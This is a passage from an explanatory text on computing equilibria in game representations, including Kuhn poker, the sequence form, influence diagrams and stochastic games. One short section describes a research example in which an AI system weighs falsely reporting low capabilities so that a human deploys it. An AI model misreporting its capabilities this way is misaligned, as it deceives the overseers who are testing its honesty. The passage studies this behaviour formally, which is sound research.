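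That generality makes expected utility harder to compute. Suppose a circuit gives Alice a payoff of 1 for some combinations of her opponents' actions and 0 for the rest, and each opponent chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin. Her average payoff is the fraction of combinations that give her 1. It is above zero exactly when at least one such combination exists, and deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is NP-complete. So a computer can quickly calculate Alice's payoff for any one combination of actions, but probably not her average over all of them. The counting method from the coffee-shop game doesn't help, because an arbitrary circuit's output may depend on which player took each action.

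Researchers often use circuit games to prove hardness results because the input is short. If the input were an exponentially large table, an algorithm would take exponential time just to read it. With a short input, a hardness result reflects the difficulty of finding the equilibrium.

No compact form, including circuits, can shorten the description of most games. With twenty players, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1, there are $2^{20{,}971{,}520}$ different games but fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ descriptions of a million bits or less, so almost all of the games need longer descriptions under any scheme. Compact forms are therefore useful only if the games people care about are exceptions. Jiang (2016), in *Solving large structured games*, argues that they are, because people tend to define games with a few sentences, formulas and rules. This is a good reason to expect short descriptions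 of poker or a formal auction, whose rules somebody wrote down, but a weaker one for a market or a traffic network, where the short rule is an analyst's model and the real payoffs may be more complicated.

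## Game trees, hidden information and the sequence form

The compact forms in the previous section describe games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. In poker or a negotiation, players take turns and learn things as they play. The *extensive form* describes such a game as a tree. Each point in the tree is a *history*, meaning everything that has happened so far, and each branch out of it is a possible move. The points where the game ends give each player's payoff. Random events, such as dealing cards, are moves by an extra player called *chance*, whose probabilities everyone knows.

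In a game with *perfect information*, such as chess, players always know the whole history. *Backward induction* solves these games by starting at a final decision, picking the best move there, replacing the decision with the resulting payoff, and repeating until it reaches the start. Kroer calls these games trivially solvable if one can go through the whole tree, but the tree for chess is too large for that.

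This method fails when information is hidden, because a player may not know which point of the tree she has reached. An *information set* is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart, so she has to use the same strategy at all of them.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, reduced poker to a game that he could solve by hand. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Alice and Bob each pay 1 into the pot and get one card, which they keep hidden. Alice moves first, and either player can bet 1 more. The betting can go in five ways:

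| Alice | Bob | Alice again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | higher card wins 1 |
| check | bet | fold | Bob wins 1 |
| check | bet | call | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | fold | | Alice wins 1 |
| bet | call | | higher card wins 2 |

Each of the six possible deals can end in five ways, so the tree has 30 endings. If Alice has the Queen, she can't tell whether Bob has the Jack or the King, so those two histories form one information set. She has three information sets at the start, one for each card, and three more after she checks and Bob bets. Bob also has six, because he may hold any of three cards and face either a check or a bet.

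A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that fixes a move at every information set. Each player has six information sets with two moves at each, so each has $2^6 = 64$ pure strategies, and the normal form has 4,096 cells. Kuhn counted only 27 for Alice, because if she bets with a card, her plan doesn't need to specify her move after checking with it.

Leaving unreachable decisions out of a player's plans doesn't generally stop the number of plans from growing exponentially. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel gives an example in which one player picks one of $\ell$ moves, and the other sees that move and picks one of two replies. With $\ell = 30$, the tree has 60 endings, but the second player has more than a billion plans.

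### Randomising one decision at a time

A mixed strategy for Alice in Kuhn poker assigns a probability to each of her 64 plans. A *behaviour strategy* instead gives the probabilities of her moves at each information set separately, which takes only six numbers.

*Kuhn's theorem* says that mixed and behaviour strategies are equally powerful if the player has *perfect recall*, meaning that she never forgets what she knew or did. Suppose that when Alice holds the Queen, her mixed strategy is to bet with probability 1/4, check and then call a bet with probability 1/4, and check and then fold to a bet with probability 1/2. In the equivalent behaviour strategy, she checks with probability 3/4 and, if Bob then bets, calls with probability $(1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3$. Whatever strategy Bob uses, each ending of the game is equally likely under Alice's two strategies.

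Kuhn found all the optimal strategies. Bob has only one:

- **King:** he always bets or calls.
- **Queen:** he checks if Alice checks, and calls a bet one time in three.
- **Jack:** he folds to a bet, and bluffs one time in three if Alice checks.

Alice has a family of equilibrium strategies. She can bet with the Jack with any probability $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3, but she must then bet with the King with probability $3\alpha$. She always checks with the Queen, then calls a bet with probability $\alpha + 1/3$. If she checks with the Jack or King and then faces a bet, she always folds the Jack and calls with the King.

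With these probabilities, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy. If Alice checks with the Jack, she loses 1 whatever happens. If she bets with it and Bob has the King, he calls and she loses 2. If he has the Queen, he calls one time in three, so she averages $\tfrac13(-2) + \tfrac23(1) = 0$. The two cases are equally likely, so betting also loses 1 on average. If Bob called less often with the Queen, she would bluff every time.

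The game is worth −1/18 to Alice, so she loses about 5.6 units per hundred hands on average if both play optimally. Kuhn attributes her disadvantage to having to act first.

### The sequence form

Behaviour strategies are short to write down, but they make the payoffs awkward to optimise. The probability that Alice checks and then calls is the product of two of her own probabilities. Her average payoff is therefore not linear in them, so we can't apply linear programming directly.

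*Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996) uses the *sequence form* to solve this problem with a change of variables. A *sequence* is a list of a player's own moves from the start of the game to some point, including what she knew when she made them. In Kuhn poker, Alice has four sequences for each card: "check", "bet", "check, fold" and "check, call". Counting the empty sequence, before she has moved, she has 13, as does Bob.

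A *realisation plan* $x$ assigns each sequence the product of Alice's probabilities for the moves in it. For the Queen in the example above, $x$ is 3/4 for "check", 1/4 for "bet", 1/2 for "check, fold" and 1/4 for "check, call". These numbers satisfy

$$x_{\varnothing} = 1,\qquad x_{\text{check}} + x_{\text{bet}} = x_{\varnothing},\qquad x_{\text{check, fold}} + x_{\text{check, call}} = x_{\text{check}}.$$

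At each information set, the probability that Alice's own moves lead there is split among the moves available. This gives one equation for each of her six information sets, and a seventh sets the probability of the empty sequence to 1. We can write all seven as $Ex = e$, where $e$ is a 1 followed by zeros. Any nonnegative $x$ that satisfies them is a valid strategy, and we can recover the behaviour strategy by division, as in $(1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3$.

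This works because of perfect recall. All histories in an information set contain the same earlier moves by Alice, so a single sequence leads to the set.

The payoffs go into a matrix $A$ with a row for each of Alice's sequences and a column for each of Bob's. Each entry is the sum of Alice's payoffs at the endings that pair of sequences leads to, with each payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance moves on the way there. For example, if Alice checks and calls with the Queen and Bob bets with the Jack, she wins 2, and that deal has probability 1/6, so the entry is 1/3. Only 30 of the 169 entries are non-zero, one for each ending. If Bob's realisation plan is $y$, Alice's average payoff is $x^{\top}\!Ay$, which is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed.

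### The linear program

Bob wants the $y$ that makes Alice's best reply as weak as possible. For a fixed $y$, her best reply solves a linear program:

$$\max_x\; x^{\top}(Ay) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ex = e,\; x \ge 0.$$

Bob's problem is then to minimise a maximum, which is not itself a linear program. However, we can replace the maximisation with its dual, which is a minimisation with the same optimal value:

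$$\min_u\; e^{\top}u \quad\text{subject to}\quad E^{\top}u \ge Ay.$$

Now both steps are minimisations, so we can combine them by letting $y$ vary too:

$$\min_{u,\,y}\; e^{\top}u \quad\text{subject to}\quad E^{\top}u \ge Ay,\quad Fy = f,\quad y \ge 0.$$

Here $Fy = f$ are the equations for Bob's realisation plan. Solving the program gives an optimal strategy for Bob, and solving its dual gives one for Alice.

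The vector $u$ has one number for each of Alice's information sets, plus $u_0$ for the start of the game. Each number is the most Alice can earn from that information set onwards, multiplied by the probability that chance and Bob's moves allow her to reach it. The constraints determine these numbers from the end of the game back to the start, much as backward induction does. Since $e$ is a 1 followed by zeros, the quantity Bob minimises is $u_0$.

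For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 unknowns. At the optimum, the entries of $u$ for Alice's first decision are −1/3 with the Jack, −1/9 with the Queen and 7/18 with the King. The Jack's entry is −1/3 because she gets that card a third of the time and then loses 1 on average. The three entries add up to −1/18, the value of the game.

A player never has more sequences than the tree has points, so the program's size is proportional to the tree's, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The Russian mathematician I. V. Romanovskii proved an equivalent result in 1962, but English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Koller and Megiddo's *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (1992) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that used sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other.

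For two-player games that are not zero-sum, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 that the sequence form leads to a *linear complementarity problem*, a set of linear constraints plus the requirement that at least one quantity in each of certain pairs is zero. This problem is as small as the linear program for zero-sum games. A standard algorithm finds an equilibrium from it but is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman compared the sequence form with the reduced normal form in computer experiments in *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, and found that only the sequence form was practical for larger games.

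An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree can still be impractical when the tree is enormous. The tree for full-scale poker is far too big to write down, so researchers usually shrink the game or use regret-based algorithms, which improve strategies through repeated play.

### Bayesian games

In a *Bayesian game*, each player has private information, called a *type*, and all players move once, at the same time. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, a bidder's type is what the item is worth to her. The players know the probabilities of the types but not each other's actual types.

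A Bayesian game is a special case of the extensive form. Chance draws the types, and each player has one information set for each of her possible types. A bidder with ten possible valuations and ten possible bids has $10^{10}$ pure strategies but only 101 sequences, ten for each valuation plus the empty sequence. The constraints on her realisation plan require her bid probabilities to add up to 1 for each valuation. If a two-player Bayesian game is zero-sum, the linear program above solves it. Most auctions are not zero-sum between the bidders, so they need harder computations.

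### Equilibria that play badly off the expected path

A Nash equilibrium puts little restriction on decisions that never arise when everyone follows it. Suppose the drivers in Chicken move in turn, and Bob sees what Alice does before he chooses. Bob could plan to dare whatever Alice does. Her best reply is to yield, which gives her 2 instead of 0, and Bob then gets 7, his best possible payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, but Bob's threat isn't credible, because he would do better to yield if Alice dared.

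*Subgame-perfect equilibrium* rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, a part of the tree that starts at a single history and includes either all or none of each information set. In the sequential version of Chicken, Bob must yield if Alice dares and dare if she yields, so Alice dares.

Subgame perfection doesn't help in Kuhn poker, because any smaller part of the tree splits an information set, so the only subgame is the whole game. Suppose Alice uses the optimal strategy with $\alpha = 1/3$, so she always bets with the King. Her strategy could also have her fold the King, the best card in the deck, if she checks and Bob bets. This is still part of a Nash equilibrium, since she never checks with the King. The sequence form doesn't prevent it either, because the realisation plan gives probability 0 to checking with the King, so the formula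 for the probability of her next move becomes 0/0.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced *sequential equilibrium* in 1982. It gives each player a belief at every information set, meaning a probability for each history in the set, and every move must be best given these beliefs. At sets that players reach, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. At other sets, they must be the limit of the beliefs that would arise if players made every move with at least some small probability. Folding the King fails this test because calling with it wins whatever Alice believes.

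These refinements matter in practice because opponents make mistakes. Suppose Alice can stop the game at a payoff of 0 or let Bob take either 1 or 10 from her. She should stop even if Bob plans to take only 1, so his plan is part of a Nash equilibrium and has zero exploitability. But if she continues by mistake, Bob wins 1 when he could have won 10. The algorithm by von Stengel and colleagues avoids some of these problems. If its starting strategies give every plan a positive probability, it finds a *normal-form perfect* equilibrium, which remains sensible when players occasionally choose the wrong plan.

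### Public and private information

To solve only part of a game with hidden information, a program has to identify which facts are *public*, meaning that everyone learned them in a way that made it obvious that everyone had, as with a card face up on the table. A fact that two players both know may not be public, because neither may know that the other knows it.

The classical extensive form doesn't record this, because it groups histories only for the player whose turn it is and leaves out what the others know at that moment. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) showed that the missing information sometimes can't be reconstructed, since two games with different public information can have the same classical tree. When the paper applied the best existing reconstruction method to a stretch of betting in Texas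 hold'em, the method produced five public stages where a poker player would expect twelve.

Their alternative, the *factored-observation stochastic game*, has a set of world states. In each state, one or more players act, and the state changes, possibly at random. Each player then receives a reward, a private observation and a public observation that everyone shares. In Kuhn poker, a player's private observation is her card, and the public observations are the checks, bets, calls and folds.

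A *public state* is the sequence of public observations so far. In Kuhn poker, "Alice checked and Bob bet" is a public state containing six histories, one for each deal. Both players know the true history is one of these six, so they can ignore the rest of the tree.

The factored-observation model covers nearly the same games as the classical game tree. Kovařík and colleagues proved that every factored-observation game unrolls into a tree with perfect recall, and that every classical tree with perfect recall arises in this way if players can keep track of time. They argue that games without these properties can't be played in the real world against people.

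### Public belief states

At each move, a chess program looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches, rather than working out the rest of the game. This method fails in games with hidden information, because a position's value there depends on more than the position itself.

In a game with hidden information, the value of a position depends on how likely the player is to be in it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. Alice moves first, but Bob doesn't see her move. Her optimal strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and each move is then worth 0 to her. A program that looked one move ahead and found three positions worth 0 would have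 no reason to prefer this strategy to always playing rock. But if Alice always played rock, Bob would always play paper.

The solution is to use a *public belief state*, which consists of the public state and, for each player, the probability of each thing they might privately know. In Kuhn poker, suppose Alice bets with the King every time and with the Jack one time in three. If Bob has the Queen and sees a bet, he believes Alice has the Jack with probability 1/4. Calling then has an average payoff of −1, the same as folding. If Alice always bet with the Jack as well, calling would average 0 and Bob would always call. The public state, "Alice bet", is the same in both cases, but the belief state and its value are different.

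Brown and colleagues explain why this works by imagining a card game with a referee. Each player has one of 52 cards, but only the referee can see them. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks a move using the probabilities for her actual card. Both players then update the probabilities of both hands by Bayes' rule. If the players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically identical to the original, but neither player has private information. A belief state consists of the public history and 104 probabilities, and a "move" is a list of 156 probabilities. In two-player zero-sum games, each belief state has a unique value, so a program can learn to estimate these values and look ahead as in chess. Their program, ReBeL, uses this approach, and they proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium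 in any two-player zero-sum game.

Knowing the value of part of a game is not enough to play it safely. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, if Bob assumes that Alice plays 40-40-20, every reply is worth 0 to him, so he might play rock every time. Alice could then switch to paper and win every round. Kovařík and colleagues therefore distinguish between solving a subgame for its value and recovering an optimal strategy for it. Programs that search during play need extra safeguards so that an opponent can't profit by changing how she plays earlier in the game. The assumption that players know each other's strategies is also false against people, who don't reveal their probabilities.

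### Imperfect recall and teams

Perfect recall fails for a team whose members can't share what they know, though it seems like a harmless assumption about a single person. Bridge partners, for example, have the same goal but can't show each other their cards. If we treat them as one player, that player "forgets" one hand when playing the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are on a team against Carol, and all three choose heads or tails at the same time. The team wins 1 from Carol if Alice and Bob match each other and Carol chooses the opposite side. Otherwise nobody wins. If Alice and Bob randomise independently, the most they can guarantee is an average of 1/4, which they get by each flipping a fair coin. But if they secretly flip one coin beforehand and both follow it, they always match, and Carol guesses wrong half the time, so they average 1/2.

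In this game, using the secret coin is a mixed strategy for the team that no behaviour strategy can match, so Kuhn's theorem fails without perfect recall. The difference can be much bigger than a factor of two, and in some games it grows in proportion to the number of endings in the tree.

If the team is treated as a single player but its members can't use a shared coin, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Whatever Carol does, the team's best reply is for both members to choose heads or both to choose tails, with certainty. Carol's best reply is then to copy them, and the team does better by switching.

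Koller and Megiddo proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff. The following game shows why. Alice and Bob are a team, acting together as one player with imperfect recall. Chance picks one clause from a logical formula, such as "P or Q or not R". Alice sees the clause and names one of its variables. Bob hears only that name and answers "true" or "false". The team wins if his answer makes the clause true. Bob's answers assign a truth value to each variable, so the team can win every time exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. The tree is small and there is no opponent, so the difficulty comes entirely from Alice being unable to tell Bob which clause she saw.

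If teammates can agree on a plan in advance, the game can be converted into a two-player one with perfect recall. In one conversion, the team first secretly picks a complete plan for Bob, and Alice then plays knowing that plan. In the coin game, the team picks Bob's side at random and Alice matches it, which gives the value of 1/2. The converted game has a separate copy of the tree for each of Bob's plans, so it can be exponentially larger than the original.

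Another conversion uses public states. The factored-observation model also covers games in which all players share one payoff, as in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021). In the converted game, a coordinator sees only public information and gives each teammate a rule that assigns an action to each possible private hand. The coordinator never forgets anything, so the converted game has perfect recall. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of private hands. With two actions, there are eight possible rules for each teammate when there are three possible cards, but about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ when there are 52.

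## Influence diagrams and stochastic games

A game tree has a separate branch for every possible history, even when most of the history makes no difference to what happens next. An influence diagram instead shows each choice once, along with what depends on it. In a stochastic game, play can return to the same situations, so a short description can cover a game that never ends.

### Multi-agent influence diagrams

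An *influence diagram* shows one person's decision problem, with arrows between the factors that matter to it. Koller and Milch extended the idea to several players in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) and published a longer version in 2003. According to *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025), only the multi-agent kind represents an adversary's move as a strategic choice.

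A multi-agent diagram has three kinds of node, and its arrows never form a loop. A *chance node* is a random event, with a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. A *utility node* gives one player a payoff that depends on the nodes pointing to it, and a player's total payoff is the sum over her utility nodes. A *decision node* is a choice by one player, and the arrows into it, called *information links*, show what she knows when she chooses. It has no table until she picks a *decision rule*, which gives the probability of each action for each combination of values she might observe.

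*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job-market game as an example. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, and only she knows which. She decides whether to go to university. A firm then sees her education but not her temperament, and decides whether to hire her. A job raises her payoff by 5, and university lowers it by 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

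The diagram's five nodes are temperament, education, hiring and the two payoffs. Arrows run from temperament to education and both payoffs, from education to hiring and the worker's payoff, and from hiring to both payoffs. No arrow runs from temperament to hiring, because the firm can't see temperament.

The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires people without degrees. The worker averages 5.
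- Everybody goes, because the firm hires all graduates and at most three in five of the others. The worker averages 3.5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard-working ones go half the time. One in three of those without degrees is then hard-working, so the firm loses 1/3 on average whether it hires or rejects them. It hires four in five of them and every graduate, and the worker averages 4.

For a game this small, the diagram saves little, since it needs 14 numbers (two probabilities, eight payoffs for the worker and four for the firm) and the tree needs 18. The gap widens with more players. In an example from Koller and Milch, each landowner along a new road has a private fact about their plot. The owners build in turn from north to south and see only what stands immediately to the north. Each owner's payoff depends on the private fact, their own building, and the buildings to the north, to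 the south and across the road. If facts and buildings each come in three types, an extra owner adds at most 246 numbers to the diagram but multiplies the number of endings in the tree by nine. With ten owners, the diagram needs at most 2,460 numbers, while the tree has about 3.5 billion endings.

### Strategic relevance

The worker can't choose well without knowing how the firm will treat graduates. The firm sees whether she has a degree, but it also needs to know her plan, because the plan determines what a degree reveals about her temperament. Koller and Milch call this dependence *strategic relevance*. One decision relies on another if changing only the rule at the second can make a rule that was best for the first no longer best.

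Their test for relevance uses only the arrows. To check whether decision $D$ relies on decision $D'$, add an imaginary node pointing to $D'$, which stands for the rule used there. Then ask whether information could pass from this node to the payoffs that $D$ can affect, given $D$ and everything its player sees. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but two things block it:

- A known node blocks a path unless the path's arrows meet head to head there.
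- A node where two arrows do meet head to head blocks the path unless that node, or something downstream of it, is known.

For the firm, one path runs from the imaginary node to education, back up the arrow to temperament and down to the firm's payoff. This path is open because two arrows meet at education, which the firm sees. The firm therefore relies on the worker. For the worker, a path runs from the imaginary node through hiring to her payoff. This path is also open, because she doesn't know the hiring decision when she chooses, so she relies on the firm.

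If the test finds no open path, $D$ does not rely on $D'$, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If it finds one, $D$ relies on $D'$ for some probabilities and payoffs, but not necessarily for those in a particular game.

A *relevance graph* has a point for each decision and an arrow for each reliance. In the job-market game, the two decisions rely on each other, so an algorithm has to solve them together. Now suppose the firm cares about education itself. It gains 3 by hiring a graduate, loses 2 by hiring anyone else and gets 0 if it hires nobody. There is no longer an arrow from temperament to the firm's payoff, which closes the path, so the firm's decision no longer relies on the worker's.

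We can now solve the decisions one at a time, starting with the firm, which hires only graduates. Given that rule, the worker ends up with 4 from going to university if she is hard-working and 3 if she is lazy, but 0 if she doesn't go, so she goes in either case. This is backward induction, and it works here even though the firm still can't see her temperament.

If the relevance graph has loops, Koller and Milch's algorithm groups the decisions that rely on one another. It starts with a group that relies on nothing outside itself, finds an equilibrium for that group, treats the resulting rules as fixed probabilities and moves on to the next group. They proved that the combined strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if every player has perfect recall. In the road example, only the decisions of owners facing each other have to be solved together. Their program solved a game with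 34 owners in an hour and 21 minutes, although its tree would have about $3 \times 10^{32}$ endings.

### Where the savings run out

Hammond and colleagues found that splitting the influence diagram into parts solved a nine-player game about a thousand times faster than solving the game tree. In this game, pairs of players try to match or mismatch each other's coins, while one extra player wants everyone to show heads. They chose a game that separates easily into pairs, however, and they expect the two methods to take similar times when a game has no separable parts.

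Calculating average payoffs can also take a lot of computation. Algorithms for influence diagrams do it by building tables over groups of variables, and the size of the largest table grows exponentially with treewidth. *A Sampling-Based Approach to Computing Equilibria in Succinct Extensive-Form Games* (Dudík and Gordon, 2012) gives an example in which players on a square grid each have three actions and play a small game with each neighbour. On a 20-by-20 grid, 1,200 numbers are enough to describe all the players' strategies, but the largest table has about 3.5 billion entries.

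Diagrams are also wasteful when the moves available depend on earlier moves, because every decision node appears in every play of the game. In Dudík and Gordon's example, a three-player poker game, betting often stops early. With eight cards, describing the strategies takes 3,968 numbers in the natural diagram and 1,344 in a form that leaves out unneeded bets and impossible deals.

### Ruling out implausible equilibria

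In the version of the job market where the firm wants graduates, if the firm plans to reject everybody, the worker doesn't go to university, and rejecting her is the firm's best response. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the plan to reject graduates isn't credible, because the firm would gain 3 by hiring one.

Subgame perfection on the tree doesn't exclude this equilibrium, because the tree, like Kuhn poker's, has no subgame smaller than the whole game. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) instead defines subgames on the diagram, as parts that can be solved without knowing the decision rules used elsewhere. The firm's hiring decision is such a part, so this version of subgame perfection excludes the bad equilibrium. Every subgame of the tree corresponds to one in the diagram, but the diagram can have more.

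They also adapted *trembling-hand perfection*, due to Reinhard Selten, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes. In their example, two governments' cyber-defence algorithms each decide whether to attack the other. Attacking is better unless the other side is certain to hold back, in which case the two choices are equally good. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it fails once either side might attack by mistake.

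### Causal games

In the *causal games* of Hammond and colleagues, arrows must represent cause and effect, whereas in an ordinary influence diagram they may show only that two events tend to go together. This lets an analyst calculate the effect of an outside intervention, which depends on whether the players know about it before they choose their strategies.

Suppose a government sends the worker to university without telling the firm, so the firm keeps its old hiring rule. If that rule comes from an equilibrium where the firm hires all graduates, she averages 3.5. If it comes from the equilibrium where nobody was expected to have a degree, the firm might reject graduates, and she could average as little as −1.5. If the government instead announces a lottery that sends half of all workers, a degree is unrelated to temperament, so the firm hires everybody and the worker averages $5 - \tfrac12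 \times 1.5 = 4.25$.

A *structural causal game* puts all the randomness into separate hidden variables, and fixed rules determine everything else from them. An analyst can then work out what would have happened in a particular case, such as how a worker who stayed away would have fared had she gone. To do this, the analyst updates the hidden variables to fit what happened, changes the decision and recalculates.

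Hammond and colleagues also applied causal games to a proposal by Britain's financial regulator to stop home insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. The regulator expected customers to gain, but in a model with two firms and real market data, the ban cut the average customer's benefit from £52 to £23. This happened because firms preferred to keep prices high for the 28% of customers who never switch. Combining the ban with free switching raised the benefit to £72. The model is very simple, so these figures are better read as an illustration than a forecast.

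### Incentives and mistaken beliefs of AI agents

Researchers use these diagrams to study what an AI agent's objective rewards it for doing. A diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if some path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's payoff. A *response incentive* exists when every optimal policy reacts to the variable.

Hammond and colleagues apply both ideas to an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't see, and both get the same reward. The robot can see the human's actions, which depend on those preferences, so the diagram allows an incentive to respond to the preferences, as the designers would want. It also allows an incentive to influence the state of the world, which a helpful robot needs. The tests cover a single agent making a single decision. They identify incentives that some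 choice of payoffs would create, so a particular agent may not have them.

An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) assumes that all players know which game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI system has high capabilities with probability 0.1, and reports them as high or low. It gets 1 if a human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human already knows the true level and is testing the AI's honesty. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying. But the AI believes that the human wants to avoid dangerous capabilities and sees only the report.

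In the game the AI thinks it is playing, it benefits from always reporting low capabilities, because the human would then average $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ by deploying it. In reality, a highly capable system that does this gets caught lying, and the human rejects it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of either game, so solving either one alone would not predict it.

Foxabbott and colleagues represent a game as a collection of influence diagrams, each paired with every agent's beliefs about which diagram is correct and about other agents' beliefs. Nash equilibria still exist in this framework, but the researchers argue that these equilibria often prescribe odd behaviour when beliefs conflict. They propose cutting off the chain of beliefs at a finite depth, finding best responses at the deepest level and working back up.

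*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds a game from a causal model. At each step of the game, agents intervene on the variables they control, which moves the system from one state to another.

### Stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced *stochastic games*, also called *Markov games*, in 1953. The game is always in one of a set of states, and the two players, Alice and Bob, know which one. In each round they choose actions at the same time, Alice receives a payoff from Bob, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions. Payoffs are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per round. Shapley's original version instead had a positive chance of stopping after every round, which has the same effect.

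The value $V(s)$ of starting in state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,b}\Big[\, r(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $r$ is the immediate payoff, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and val is the minimax value of the matrix with a row for each of Alice's actions and a column for each of Bob's. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with any guess for $V$, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating.

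For example, suppose Alice smuggles goods across a border by one of two roads, and Bob can guard only one road a day. If he guards hers, she earns nothing and the border closes for the next day, when neither can act. Otherwise she earns 2 on the north road or 1 on the south road, and the border stays open. Let $\gamma = 1/2$.

Starting from a guess of 0 for both states, the matrix for an open border contains only today's payoffs:

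| | Bob guards north | Bob guards south |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes north** | 0 | 2 |
| **Alice goes south** | 1 | 0 |

Alice does best to go north a third of the time, which earns 2/3 on average whatever Bob does. The new guesses are 2/3 for an open border and 0 for a closed one. In the next round, the 2 and the 1 each grow by half of 2/3, to 7/3 and 4/3, because the border stays open in those cases. Alice now goes north with probability 4/11, and the value of an open border rises to $\tfrac{4}{11} \times \tfrac73 = \tfrac{28}{33}$, or about 0.85. A closed border is worth half of 2/3, which is 1/3. Further rounds raise the value of an open border to 0.97 and then 1.03, and it approaches 1.087. In the limit, Alice goes north about 36% of the time.

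Discounting makes this converge. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. Future values enter the matrices averaged over next states and multiplied by $\gamma$, so the matrix entries differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. The values of the matrices then also differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, since Alice can keep her old strategy and lose no more than that. So each round multiplies the largest error in the guess by at most $\gamma$. In the smuggling game the error at least halves every round, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it can take 69 rounds to halve.

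Shapley also showed that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. This can fail when players care about their long-run average payoff instead. In the *Big Match*, which David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson solved in 1968, Bob picks 0 or 1 each day and Alice earns 1 if she guesses correctly. The first time she guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever. If she guesses 1 with the same positive probability every day, Bob can hold her average to zero by always picking 0, and if she never guesses 1, he can do so by always picking 1. She can still guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as she likes, but only by adjusting her guesses to Bob's past choices.

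In games that aren't zero-sum, the matrices in Shapley's equation have no single value, and even equilibria in which the players' strategies depend only on the current state are hard to compute.

### Computing exact values

Value iteration gives better and better approximations, but the exact value can be irrational even when all the payoffs are whole numbers. In the smuggling game it is $(4\sqrt{19} - 12)/5$.

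*Turn-based* games, in which only one player acts in each state, are simpler. Each matrix has a single row or column, so its value is a maximum or minimum. Neither player needs to randomise, and the values are fractions if the inputs are. Thomas Hansen, Peter Bro Miltersen and Uri Zwick proved that, for any fixed discount factor, an algorithm that repeatedly improves one player's strategy finds the exact answer in polynomial time. The bound on its running time grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

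In a *mean-payoff game*, two players, Alice and Bob, push a token along the arrows of a graph. Each arrow has a number, and Alice wants the long-run average of the numbers along the token's path to be high, while Bob wants it to be low. A *parity game* has numbers on the points instead, and Alice wins if the largest number that the token visits infinitely often is even. Software verification uses parity games to check whether a program meets its specification. Any parity game can be converted efficiently into a mean-payoff game, and any mean-payoff game into a turn-based stochastic game, so a fast algorithm for turn-based stochastic games would solve all three.

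For all three, a claim about who wins or whether the value exceeds a given number can be checked quickly using a player's strategy. Alice's strategy proves a true claim, and Bob's disproves a false one, because once one player's strategy is fixed, only the other has choices left, and the best reply is easy to find. Problems with short proofs for both answers are very unlikely to be NP-complete, yet for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for these.

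In 2017, Cristian Calude and colleagues found a *quasipolynomial* algorithm for parity games, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size. For mean-payoff and stochastic games, the best general algorithms took roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}\log n}$ steps for $n$ states. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results by an unreleased OpenAI model as of October 7, 2026, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for all three kinds of game. As a rough comparison, with 1,024 states $2^{\sqrt{n}\log_2 n}$ is $2^{320}$, while a quasipolynomial bound of $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{100}$. Both are impractical, but the second grows far more slowly.

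### Mean-field games

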